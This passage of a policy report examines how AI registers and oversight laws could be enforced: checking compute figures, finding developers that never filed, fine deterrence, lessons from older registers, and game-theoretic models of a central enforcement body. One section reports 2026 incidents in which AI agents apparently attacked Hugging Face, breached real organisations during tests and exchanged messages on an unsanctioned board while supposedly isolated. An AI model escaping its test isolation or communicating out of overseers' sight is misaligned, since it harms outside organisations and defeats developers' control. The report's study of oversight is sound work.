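Other institutions will do part of the checking. A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A proposed second version of the law would require independent audits licensed by the state, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If developers paid the auditors, the state would spend less, but it would have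 to make sure that the auditors were not lenient with their clients.

### How to check a compute figure

Officials can check a developer's figure against its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose time waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults. Large training runs often achieve between 30% and 50%, but outsiders seldom know the figure for a particular run.

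Commerce's rule would have applied to clusters starting at a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In 30 days (2.59 million seconds), a cluster of that speed could perform at most 2.59 × 10^26 operations. The actual total depends on utilisation.

| Utilisation | Training compute after 30 days | Days needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^25 | 58 |
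| 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 39 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 29 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 23 |
| 60% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 19 |

If officials know the chips and the dates exactly, but know only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, their highest estimate of the compute used is three times their lowest. If the number of chips and the running time could each also be wrong by 10%, the estimates run from 4.2 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 operations, about a 4.5-fold range. A developer that reported 35% utilisation would be just below a threshold of 10^26, and nobody could refute its report from the hardware alone. Even if they knew the chips and dates exactly, officials could be sure whether a run crossed the threshold only if it lasted less than 19 days or more than 58.

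McKernon and colleagues wanted the reported figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment. If the true utilisation were 40%, the assessor would have to estimate it at between 36% and 44%, which requires the developer's own training logs.

Peak speed can also be misleading. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so officials need to know which the developer used. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a speed that assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Commerce's draft avoided that problem by defining a cluster's speed "without sparsity".

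Other records can narrow the range or expose a false entry.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | A second total, from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule | Whether the developer reported both honestly |
| Itemised cloud bill | Chip-hours rented, and when | Utilisation, and how much of the time went on training |
| Electricity use | The rough size of a site and when it was busy | Whether it was training models or running them for customers |
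| Chip sales records | Who could afford a large run | Resale, rental and what the owner did with the chips |
| Outside estimates from benchmark scores | Which models deserve a closer look | The actual compute, especially as algorithms improve |

The check in the first row takes the least work. An official can do the multiplication in a minute and ask the developer about any large difference between the result and the hardware total. To deceive the official, a developer would have to falsify its model size, training data, hardware and dates consistently, and a cloud provider could still contradict it.

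The authority also needs the right to see the records. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the AI Office can demand technical documents and evaluate models itself. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also fine a company merely for refusing a request for information.

### Finding a developer that never filed

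All these checks require knowing which company to ask. The Federal Register notice estimated the hours companies would spend complying with the rule, but not what it would cost the government to find companies that ignored it.

Cloud providers are one source of leads. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that Commerce's unfinished rule on foreign customers would have required a provider to report a relevant training run if it knew of one or was aware of a high probability of one. A provider therefore couldn't have deliberately avoided finding out. The rule would have cost the government little, because providers would have monitored the customers themselves. But it would have missed American customers and anyone who owned their own chips.

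Large private clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts. A site of that size usually needs local permits and either a grid connection or its own power plant. Smaller or scattered clusters are much easier to miss.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as posted on Public.Law, requires New York to publish a list of large developers that have filed. Rivals, journalists and employees can then see who is missing. The attorney general also runs a portal where tech workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. These leads cost the state little, but are most likely to identify companies that people already know.

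Smaller developers are harder to track. They must report incidents to DIGIT but don't have to register, so DIGIT will have no official list of them.

### When a fine deters

In the usual economic model, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if

probability of detection × fine > gain from not complying

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

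The maximum fine of $1 million is enough to stop a company from skipping paperwork. If a required document costs $50,000 to prepare, the fine deters once the chance of detection exceeds 5%. But if an honest incident report would delay a product and cost the company $5 million, the fine wouldn't deter the company from concealing the incident, even if detection were certain.

eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that the earlier version of the bill had fines of $10 million to $30 million, and that Hochul proposed cutting them to $1 million. With a $10 million fine, the same company would expect to lose money by concealing the incident if it thought the chance of detection was above 50%.

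Failing to register carries a different penalty, $1,000 a day plus the company's unpaid share of DIGIT's costs. If that share were $1 million a year, a company that didn't register for a year would save $1 million if nobody noticed and pay about $1.37 million if the state caught it. On those numbers alone, a company would expect to save money by not registering unless the chance of detection was above about 73%. For OpenAI or Anthropic that chance is close to 100%, and they would also be breaking the ban on operating without a current statement. The penalty is a much weaker deterrent for a company that officials have never heard of.

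Small developers may face even smaller penalties. According to National Law Review, the $1 million and $3 million penalties apply to failures by large frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but these fines would give them no reason to do so.

In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It rises above €15 million, which is already about 15 times New York's maximum, once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, it is €1.5 billion. A 10% chance of paying that is an expected loss of €150 million, which would outweigh any smaller gain from not complying.

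A company will also consider whether officials would impose the maximum fine. If it sees a 30% chance of being caught and then a 30% chance of receiving the full fine, the expected cost of a €1.5 billion fine is €135 million. Political pressure can make a full fine less likely. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

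### Would reporting have helped in 2026?

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Two reporting duties were in force. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 4 August if the period started on 20 July. The EU also requires reports of serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish developers for failing to report. OpenAI seems to have notified the EU anyway.

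California's duty probably did not apply. New York's law, whose definitions are close to California's, lists four kinds of critical incident, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley. Two require a death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth could cover a break-in that hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. A lawyer could argue that this was deception, or that it was only a poorly isolated test.

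If New York's 72-hour deadline had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. The 72 hours start only when a developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred, which took OpenAI a week after the attack. Better monitoring of the test would therefore have helped more than a shorter deadline. A register would have added nothing, because officials already knew who OpenAI was.

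Reports might have helped by warning other developers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic had noticed the first breach at once and the law had required Anthropic to report it, officials could have told OpenAI to check its own test environments well before July.

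The delay was longer in the case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The event took place in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, at least nine weeks later. A 15-day deadline could have cut more than six weeks from that delay, provided the developer knew what had happened. California's reports go to a state office and the EU's to the AI Office, so neither duty would have guaranteed that Australia was told. New York's office may pass reports to other authorities but does not have to. A duty to tell the affected organisation directly would have suited this case better than any of these three duties.

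### How long checking stays cheap

Supporters of registration can reply that this work is affordable because few companies train frontier models, and the evidence from 2024 to 2026 supports them. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to report, all of them well-resourced, and the AI Office singled out about ten in August 2026. These companies are well known, their data centres are very large, and many of their employees would notice a false filing. If a thorough check takes one specialist three months, four specialists could check 15 models in a year.

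The work of checking filings grows quickly if the threshold stays fixed. The 2025 forecast in the section on thresholds had a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Checking each model once within a year would take about 20 specialists at the higher threshold and 41 at the lower one. They would cost little compared with the training runs, but New York and the EU would have to compete for them with the companies they supervise.

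Finding developers who do not file also becomes expensive as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer could match the model in the worked example two years later by using roughly 11,000 chips for a month instead of 100,000. Many more companies can rent 11,000 chips, and that many are much harder to spot from power use or chip sales. Commerce expected to update its thresholds to limit the number of companies covered. That would hold down the cost of reading filings, but it would not help find the developers that the higher threshold left out.

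## What do registers of chemicals, clinical trials, firearms, drones and company owners show?

Officials checked filings and looked for people who hadn't filed long before anyone proposed registering AI models. The older registers varied a lot in how quickly they opened and how long they lasted. The US drone register opened in two months and still exists. Canada's register of rifles and shotguns took three years to open, and the government later abolished it. The US register of company owners also took three years to open, and the government later exempted nearly everyone from it.

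### Chemicals

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its first inventory of chemicals on the US market 32 months later, in June 1979. Companies could list an existing substance just by reporting that they made or imported it. About 62,000 substances entered this way, without any tests. In 2006 GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 82,000 chemicals in the inventory, about three-quarters of which had been there from the start.

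The EPA could order companies to test a chemical only after showing that it might be harmful, which is hard to do without tests. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, according to GAO. Companies also introduced about 700 new chemicals a year. GAO reported in 2009 that the act did not require companies to test these for toxicity and that they generally didn't do so voluntarily.

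The EPA also kept chemicals on the inventory after companies had stopped making them. When it eventually asked companies which chemicals were still in use, it found in 2019 that only 47% of those listed were (40,655 of 86,228).

Congress strengthened the act in 2016, partly because of a long-standing concern that the EPA lacked the authority to obtain information, according to Yen and Bowers's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021). The stronger powers came 40 years after the original law, and the agency did not have enough staff to use them on time. It has since missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

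The European Union took the opposite approach in REACH, a regulation it adopted in December 2006. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) compared the two systems. REACH makes companies supply the evidence, and a company that doesn't register a substance may not sell it. According to McKernon and colleagues, the duty covers any substance that a company makes in the EU or imports in amounts above one tonne a year, and the entry must include safety and toxicity data.

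The EU phased in the deadlines by quantity:

1. Between June and December 2008, companies pre-registered the existing substances they planned to keep selling.
2. By the end of November 2010 they registered substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, and smaller amounts of the most hazardous ones.
3. By the end of May 2013 they registered substances above 100 tonnes.
4. By the end of May 2018 they registered everything else above one tonne.

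Officials expected around 180,000 pre-registrations and received about 2.7 million, partly because companies pre-registered substances just in case. The later deadlines still held, and by the end of the 2018 registration round the European Chemicals Agency had entries for more than 21,000 substances.

Many of those entries were incomplete. Until 2016, the agency relied on software to check whether a company had filled in the required fields. Staff then began to look at some of the contents as part of that check. In the agency's full compliance checks in 2018, about three-quarters of the dossiers lacked important safety information. The share among all dossiers is probably lower, because the agency picks dossiers that look weak. But a company could file a poor dossier, receive a registration number and sell its product for years before anyone objected.

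REACH still collected far more safety data than the American inventory did, mostly because of who had to produce the evidence and what happened if they didn't. New York's register of AI developers is closer to the American inventory because it mainly records who the developers are, though the state collects some risk information through other requirements.

Exempting existing AI models from a register would do less damage than exempting existing chemicals did. A chemical can stay on the market for decades, but a leading AI model is overtaken within weeks, so models that predate the register would soon be a small share of those in use. Models with published weights are an exception, because people can keep using and modifying them indefinitely.

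### Clinical trials

A US law of November 1997 required the government to set up a public register of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened 27 months later, in February 2000. One purpose was to help patients find trials. Researchers also wanted a register because drug companies could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Many companies ignored the duty to register their trials, or entered so little that a reader couldn't tell which drug they were testing.

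Medical journals increased the registration of clinical trials by making it a condition of publication. In September 2004 a committee of editors, including those of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that their journals would stop publishing trials that were not in a public register. New trials had to be registered before the first patient enrolled, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. In a 2005 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Zarin, Tse and Ide reported that the number of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year, an increase of 73%.

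The editors could enforce registration without a statute, inspectors or fines because researchers depend on publication in good journals and an editor can look up a registration number in a minute. The leading journals also acted together, so a researcher rejected by one couldn't simply go to its closest rival. Their rule put no pressure on a company that never planned to publish a trial.

The journals got researchers to register their trials, but often not properly. Zarin and her colleagues found that 24% of the industry trials added in those five months had the main outcome left blank. A researcher who doesn't state in advance which result the trial is meant to measure can choose a flattering one later. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues examined 147 published trials that had been adequately registered and found that in 31% of them, the outcomes in the article differed from those in the register.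 The editors had refused unregistered trials but had not checked the articles against the register.

Congress widened the legal duty in September 2007, requiring companies and universities to post the results of most trials of approved drugs and devices within a year of completion or risk a fine of up to $10,000 a day. The detailed rule was due in 2010, but the health department didn't finish it until September 2016. It took effect in January 2017, more than nine years after the law.

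A 2020 *Lancet* study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that 41% of 4,209 trials with results due had posted them on time, and 64% had posted them at all. The Food and Drug Administration, which can impose the fines, hadn't imposed any. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

At the maximum rate, an organisation one year late would owe $3.65 million. The public website showed which results were missing, so offenders were easy to find. Many organisations still missed the deadline because they had no reason to expect a fine.

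The register probably still improved research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit from the treatment, and afterwards only 2 of 25 did. They thought this was mainly because researchers had begun to declare in advance which outcomes they would measure. The study can't prove that, because other things changed in the same period, including the treatments that doctors already gave patients in the comparison groups.

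### Canada's rifles and shotguns

Canada had registered handguns since 1934. The Firearms Act of December 1995 extended registration to rifles and shotguns and required every gun owner to have a licence. The new register opened in December 1998, three years after the Act passed. Owners had until January 2003 to register their guns, according to the *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) by the RCMP, the national police force.

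The justice department had forecast that the programme would cost C$119 million over five years and bring in C$117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers C$2 million to pay. By 2000 it expected spending to exceed C$1 billion by 2005. The main account of what went wrong is the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The auditors had to stop checking the accounts because the department's figures were too unreliable. The Office of the Auditor General's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) reports a final net cost of C$946 million up to March 2005. That figure covers almost ten years instead of five and includes licensing owners as well as registering guns, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

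Several mistakes added up:

- The department expected to spend C$4.60 on processing each registration. Within two years it had raised the estimate to C$16.28 for an owner's first gun.
- It expected errors or omissions in 20% of licence applications and 40% of registrations. About 90% of applications had them, and staff had to contact many of the owners.
- Five provinces refused to administer the programme, so the federal government had to build its own offices there.
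- Contractors designed the computer system before the regulations were final. By 1999 the department had ordered more than 1,000 changes, and even a small one could take three to six months and cost millions.
- The form asked for details that criminal investigators wanted but that officials did not need to register a gun.

The government then cut and waived fees to get more people to file, which widened the deficit.

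By 1999 only about 6% of the estimated number of gun owners had applied for a licence, and fewer than 3% of the estimated number of guns were registered. To raise the numbers before the deadline, officials accepted incomplete descriptions and planned to correct them when a gun changed hands. By October 2004 they had verified 27% of registered guns. When owners later transferred almost 142,000 of the unverified guns, officials had to correct the make in 12% of the entries, the serial number in 3% and the legal class in only 0.1%. The register was therefore reliable for determining what licence someone needed, but less reliable for identifying a particular gun.

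Officials also lost track of how many owners were complying. The agency in charge estimated in its 2003–04 report that almost 90% of owners had obeyed the licensing rules, but it dropped the estimate the next year because the underlying figures were getting old.

Researchers dispute whether the law saved lives. Langmann (2020), in *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada*, compared deaths from guns with deaths from other causes between 1981 and 2016. He found that the country's gun laws were not associated with lower overall suicide or homicide rates. Among men over 45, a fall in gun suicides was associated with a rise in hangings. A review by Greenberg and colleagues was more favourable to the Canadian laws, but a published reply, *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”*, says the review left out important studies. This evidence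 bears only indirectly on the register, because Langmann tested legal changes in 1991, 1994 and 2001 that mostly concerned screening and licensing, and did not test the registration of long guns by itself.

By 2010 the expensive part of the long-gun register was over. The RCMP evaluation found that the programme was efficient, cost C$1.1 million to C$3.6 million a year and was an important tool for the police, according to *RCMP report* in Maclean's. That figure probably counts only the extra cost of keeping long guns in the register, since the government had earlier capped spending on all registration at C$25 million a year. An adviser commissioned by the RCMP estimated that abolition would save C$1.6 million to C$4 million, according to *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million* in Maclean's. A spokesman for the minister responsible was still telling journalists that the register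 had cost C$2 billion.

Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun register in 2012, partly because of money the country had already spent and couldn't recover, even though the register had become cheap to run. The new law also ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec sued to keep its share, but the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2015. When Quebec introduced its own register in 2019, it had to collect the entries again.

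### Drones

In October 2015 the US transportation secretary announced that owners of small drones would have to register them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a system in place before people received drones as Christmas presents. It opened a registration website on 21 December, 63 days after the announcement.

The FAA saved time by asking for very little. Each hobbyist gave a name, an address and an email address, paid $5 and received one number to mark on all their drones. The agency also issued the rule without first taking public comments, arguing that it couldn't wait. Almost 300,000 owners registered in the first 30 days. By May 2017 more than 800,000 had registered, though the FAA could only estimate how many had ignored the rule.

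The FAA's drone register had a weak legal basis, because Congress had barred the agency in 2012 from making new rules about model aircraft. A hobbyist named John Taylor sued, and on 19 May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the register for hobby users. The FAA offered refunds and promised to delete the entries of anyone who asked. Congress restored the duty to register in a defence bill on 12 December 2017, so the gap lasted about seven months.

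A register of owners is of limited use to a police officer who sees a drone over an airport, because the officer can't read the number on it. The FAA's answer was remote identification, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position in flight. This took much longer:

- July 2016: Congress told the FAA to develop standards.
- December 2019: the agency proposed a rule.
- January 2021: it published the final version.
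- September 2023: owners had to comply.
- March 2024: the FAA began to enforce the rule, after a delay because equipment was scarce.

The register took two months, but the first penalties came 92 months after the instruction. Even then, the Government Accountability Office reported in June 2024 that many local police forces knew little about the system and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them a convenient way to use it.

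Drone owners could register by entering facts they already knew. Remote identification required manufacturers to design equipment to a technical standard that did not yet exist, and hobbyists objected to the cost and the loss of privacy. An AI register could probably be set up as quickly as the drone register if it required only names, dates and a developer's own compute estimate. Outside verification of how much compute a developer had used would need new technical standards, as remote identification did.

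### Company owners

People who launder money often hide behind companies whose real owners nobody can identify. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to make most American companies report their real owners to a register run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. FinCEN finished the main rule in September 2022 and began accepting reports on 1 January 2024, three years after the law passed.

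FinCEN's filing system for company owners worked. It came online on the planned day, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026), although one person had complained two weeks earlier that there was still no system to file in. The form asked for each owner's name, date of birth, address and an identity document. Even so, FinCEN's help centre opened more than 355,000 enquiries, and the agency's answers to common questions grew to more than 120 entries. Fraudsters also posed as officials to get money and personal details from people who had to file.

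Companies were slow to file. Older companies had a year, but with less than two months left FinCEN had received only 6.5 million of the 32 million reports it expected, according to The Tax Adviser's *BOI update*. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide. Companies still filed nearly 4.5 million reports between then and 16 January, according to CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025), although the duty to file was in force for only a few of those days. Many owners presumably expected it to return and didn't want to risk a penalty.

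The courts restored it, and by 18 February 2025 FinCEN could enforce the law nationwide. But Donald Trump had become president in January, and on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American companies. On 26 March FinCEN exempted them altogether. By the end of 2025 the register held more than 16 million reports, about half the expected number, and only about 15,000 came from foreign companies.

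FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) justifies the exemption partly by the cost to business. It cites an estimate of $21.7 billion in labour for initial reports in the first year, or roughly $680 for each of the 32 million companies. FinCEN had published the same estimate in 2022 and gone ahead because it thought the information was worth the cost, but it reached the opposite conclusion after the change of president.

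Nobody had much chance to find out who was right. FinCEN gave access in stages, first to a handful of federal users and then to other federal agencies. It planned to admit state and local police, and banks that have to check their customers, later. The banks could have compared the register with what customers told them and refused accounts to companies that hadn't filed, but they still had no access when American companies were exempted.

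FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information about Americans (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). The reporting duty now covers about 28,000 foreign entities, fewer than one in a thousand of the companies Congress meant to cover. Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons* notes that a later administration could widen the duty again. If the data is gone, though, that administration would have to start collecting from scratch, as Quebec did.

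Congress never voted to withdraw the register. The act let the Treasury secretary exempt any class of company if the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security agreed that reports from that class would not be very useful. A power to change a compute threshold without a new statute carries the same risk, since an administration opposed to registration could set the threshold so high that no model exceeded it.

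### Why some opened faster

The periods below are measured from the law, instruction or public announcement that started each scheme. Several would be longer if measured from the first formal proposal, as the AI rules are. REACH, for example, was proposed in October 2003.

| Scheme | Started | Working from | Time taken | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical inventory | October 1976 | June 1979 | 32 months | Congress strengthened the act in 2016 |
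| EU REACH | December 2006 | June 2008 | 18 months, with the last deadline after 11 years | In force, with many incomplete dossiers |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | November 1997 | February 2000 | 27 months | Congress widened the duty in 2007 |
| Journals' rule on trials | September 2004 | September 2005 | 12 months | In force |
| Canadian long guns | December 1995 | December 1998 | 36 months | Abolished in 2012 |
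| US drone owners | October 2015 | December 2015 | 2 months | Lost in court in 2017, restored seven months later |
| US remote identification | July 2016 | March 2024 | 92 months | In force |
| US company owners | January 2021 | January 2024 | 36 months | American companies exempt since 2025 |

The drone register and the company register both asked for a few personal details, but the company register took 18 times as long to open, so the length of the form explains little of the difference. FinCEN consulted the public on its company register rule, a step the FAA had skipped for drones, and then left 15 months between the final rule and the register's opening. FinCEN also had to protect identity documents for tens of millions of people, which justified some of the extra time.

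Careful preparation did not protect the two registers that took three years once they lost political support. The drone rule was the most rushed, and the only one of these that a court struck down completely for its main group of users, but Congress quickly restored it because most members wanted drone owners to register. These cases are too few to show a statistical pattern, but they count against the idea that a register survives because officials took their time over it.

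How officials used the waiting time mattered more. The EU used its phased deadlines to register the chemicals with the largest quantities first and to learn from each round. Canada spent its three years building software for firearms rules that were still changing, and then rebuilt it. The US health department took nine years to finish its rule on clinical trial results, and more than a third of the trials in the 2020 study still had no results posted.

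### How closely do they resemble an AI register?

How well a lesson from one of these registers applies to AI depends on how many parties must register, whether officials can count the objects it covers, whether someone other than the government can refuse unregistered ones, and how quickly the objects change.

| Register | Parties or entries | Can officials count the objects? | Who else can refuse the unregistered? | How fast do the objects change? |
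|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Tens of thousands of substances | Yes, by chemical identity | Buyers in the supply chain | Slowly, with about 700 new US substances a year |
| Clinical trials | 22,714 entries by October 2005 | Mostly, since hospitals and ethics boards know of them | Journals | A trial often lasts years |
| Canadian guns | 2.46 million owners, 7.9 million guns | No, only estimate | Sellers, when a gun changes hands | Hardly at all |
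| US drones | More than 800,000 owners by 2017 | No, only estimate | Almost nobody | New models every year or so |
| US company owners | 32 million companies | Yes, since states record new companies | Banks, but they never got access | Owners change occasionally |
| Frontier AI | Up to 15 companies, on Commerce's 2024 estimate | Large clusters yes, models only partly | Cloud providers and business customers | The leading model changes about every seven weeks |

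An AI register would have far fewer entries than Canada's firearms register, so it should cost much less. The C$946 million Canada spent comes to about C$120 for each of 7.9 million guns. Even if an AI entry cost a thousand times as much, 15 entries would cost C$1.8 million, and the 165 models that forecasters expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 would cost about C$20 million. Canada's error rate doesn't transfer to AI either, because frontier developers have lawyers and engineers to complete the forms. Its software problems might recur, since a secure system is expensive even if it holds only 15 entries, and officials may be tempted to commission one before they know what information they want.

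Having fewer parties to register also changes the politics. Gun owners and small-business owners vote in every district, and many resented a duty that treated them as suspects. AI developers have few votes but a lot of money, and they can lobby on details the public never notices. The chemical industry is probably the better comparison here, and it operated for four decades under an act that rarely required it to test its chemicals.

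Officials could not say what share of Canada's guns or America's drones was missing from the registers, because they had no independent list. Companies are easier to count, since each one has to file with a state before it exists. AI models have no such clear starting point, because it isn't obvious when a model that has been fine-tuned, merged with another or distilled into a smaller one counts as new. The FAA avoided a similar problem by giving each hobbyist one number for all their drones, and New York avoided it by registering developers instead of models. A list of developers is easier to keep complete, but officials learn little from it about any particular model.

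Clinical trials are a closer parallel to training runs. Both have a planned start, cost a lot and involve people who know they are happening. The journals asked for registration before the first patient enrolled, so researchers had to state what they intended to measure before they knew the results. A developer could file a similar notice before training starts. The comparison is weaker for outcomes, because a trial has one main question, while a general-purpose model can acquire abilities nobody was looking for.

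Medical journals raised trial registrations by 73% in five months by refusing to publish unregistered trials, while more than a third of results went unposted despite a possible fine of up to $10,000 a day. Posting results is more work than registering, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the journals' advantage. It still seems likely that a quick, certain refusal works better than a large fine that is never imposed. Cloud providers and business customers could similarly refuse to deal with AI companies that don't register. But that wouldn't affect a company that trains a model on its own chips and keeps it for internal use, just as the journals' rule didn't affect drug companies that never planned to publish.

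These comparisons are all weakest on how fast the registered thing changes. A gun registered in 1999 was the same gun in 2012, so it was still useful for Canada to correct its entry years later. A toxicity study that was missing in 2018 would be just as useful to the European Chemicals Agency if it arrived in 2026. At one change every seven weeks, the top position in AI would change hands about 22 times during the three years that Canada and FinCEN took to open their registers. An office that accepts rough entries and plans to fix them later will often be fixing entries for models that few people still use.

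The five cases may also make registers look worse than they are. Auditors investigate when costs run out of control, and journalists write about lawsuits and repeals, so a register that works without trouble leaves less of a record. Canada's handgun register, for example, ran for decades before the dispute over long guns and continued after the long-gun register was repealed. Examples of success can be selective too. McKernon and colleagues, who argue for a register, list several that they consider successful, including those for medical devices and nuclear materials.

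The US Federal Select Agent Program is a register that resembles frontier AI in size, covering a few hundred laboratories and other organisations that handle dangerous germs and toxins. Each one has to report which agents it holds, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure. Inspectors confirm the answers, and the government checks the backgrounds of key staff. This suggests a government can keep a demanding register of a small, specialised group. However, a laboratory also needs official approval before it may hold these agents, so the scheme is as much a licensing system as a register.

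## How do delay and enforcement cost affect whether a central body is adopted?

The registers above relied on a government that could order people to file. AI companies or states that want a shared register must first agree to set up a central coordinating body that collects their filings, checks them and punishes breaches. All of them may be safer with such a body, but each would rather let the others pay for it. Economists call this second-order free-riding. A second-order free rider takes the precautions that an ordinary free rider would leave to others, but doesn't help pay for the inspectors.

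A government can reduce this problem at home with taxes and fines. It is harder to solve for companies that want to run their own body, and for states, because nobody can force them to join.

### When a late start stops paying

Two small examples with invented numbers show how delay and cost matter. In the first, setting up a body costs K = 6, and running it costs c = 2 a year from the day its members commit to it, since it needs staff before it can accept filings. Once it works, it brings a benefit of b = 10 a year. It starts to work after D years, and its rules lose their grip after L = 5 years because AI has changed too much. Adoption pays if

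b(L − D) > K + cL

The right-hand side is 6 + 2 × 5 = 16, so the body has to work for more than 1.6 of the five years. It is therefore worthwhile only if it starts less than 3.4 years after the members commit.

Delay would remove most of the central body's value to its members well before the deadline. Their net gain would be 15.7 if set-up took 22 months, as it did in New York, but only 2.3 if it took 38 months, as it did for the EU's duties on large models.

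| Change to the example | Latest worthwhile start |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 years |
| Set-up cost of 12 instead of 6 | 2.8 years |
| Running cost of 4 a year instead of 2 | 2.4 years |
| Benefit of 5 a year instead of 10 | 1.8 years |
| Rules lose their grip after 2.5 years instead of 5 | 1.4 years |

If AI progress became twice as fast and halved the useful life of the rules, the time available to set up a central body would shrink by more than half, because the set-up cost would stay the same. New York's 22 months would then be too long. Real rules lose value gradually, though, and a body that can update its thresholds may stay useful much longer.

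### When enough others have joined

In the second example, enforcement costs 30 in all, the members split the bill equally, and each member gains 5.

| Members | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | −5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 3 |

Members gain on balance only if at least seven companies join, so a company that might be among the first six will want to know that others are coming. If enforcement cost 60, the body would need 13 members, more than the ten or so companies at the frontier. Delay would also raise the number needed. If it cut each member's gain from 5 to 3, a body costing 30 would need 11 members.

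The body may also protect outsiders, for instance by preventing an accident that would have harmed everyone. Suppose outsiders gain 5 as well. In a body of ten, each member nets 2, but a member that leaves gets the full 5 if the other nine carry on. Members therefore have a reason to leave until only seven remain. If one of those seven left, the other six would net nothing and the body would probably close, so each of the seven does better by staying.

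### Paying for enforcement in advance

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models how a central body might arise without anyone planning it. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something at random.

Players can take part in a common project or stay out and earn a fixed amount. Each participant decides whether to contribute, and every contribution grows in value and goes to the other participants. The model allows two ways to deal with free riders:

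- Peer punishment: a player fines free riders directly after the round, at a personal cost for each one.
- Pool punishment: a player pays a fee into an enforcement fund before the round, much like a tax for the police, and pays it even if nobody misbehaves.

The outcome depends on whether the fund also fines second-order free riders, who contribute to the project but don't pay the fee. If it doesn't, they earn more than those who pay, others copy them, and the fund runs out of money. Only a seventh of the players support the fund in the long run. If it does fine free riders, nearly everyone ends up paying, and pool punishment replaces peer punishment. The fund can find them easily because it knows who has paid, whereas peer punishers can't tell who would refuse to punish until somebody misbehaves.

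New York's penalty for failing to register works in a similar way, because it includes the developer's unpaid share of the office's costs.

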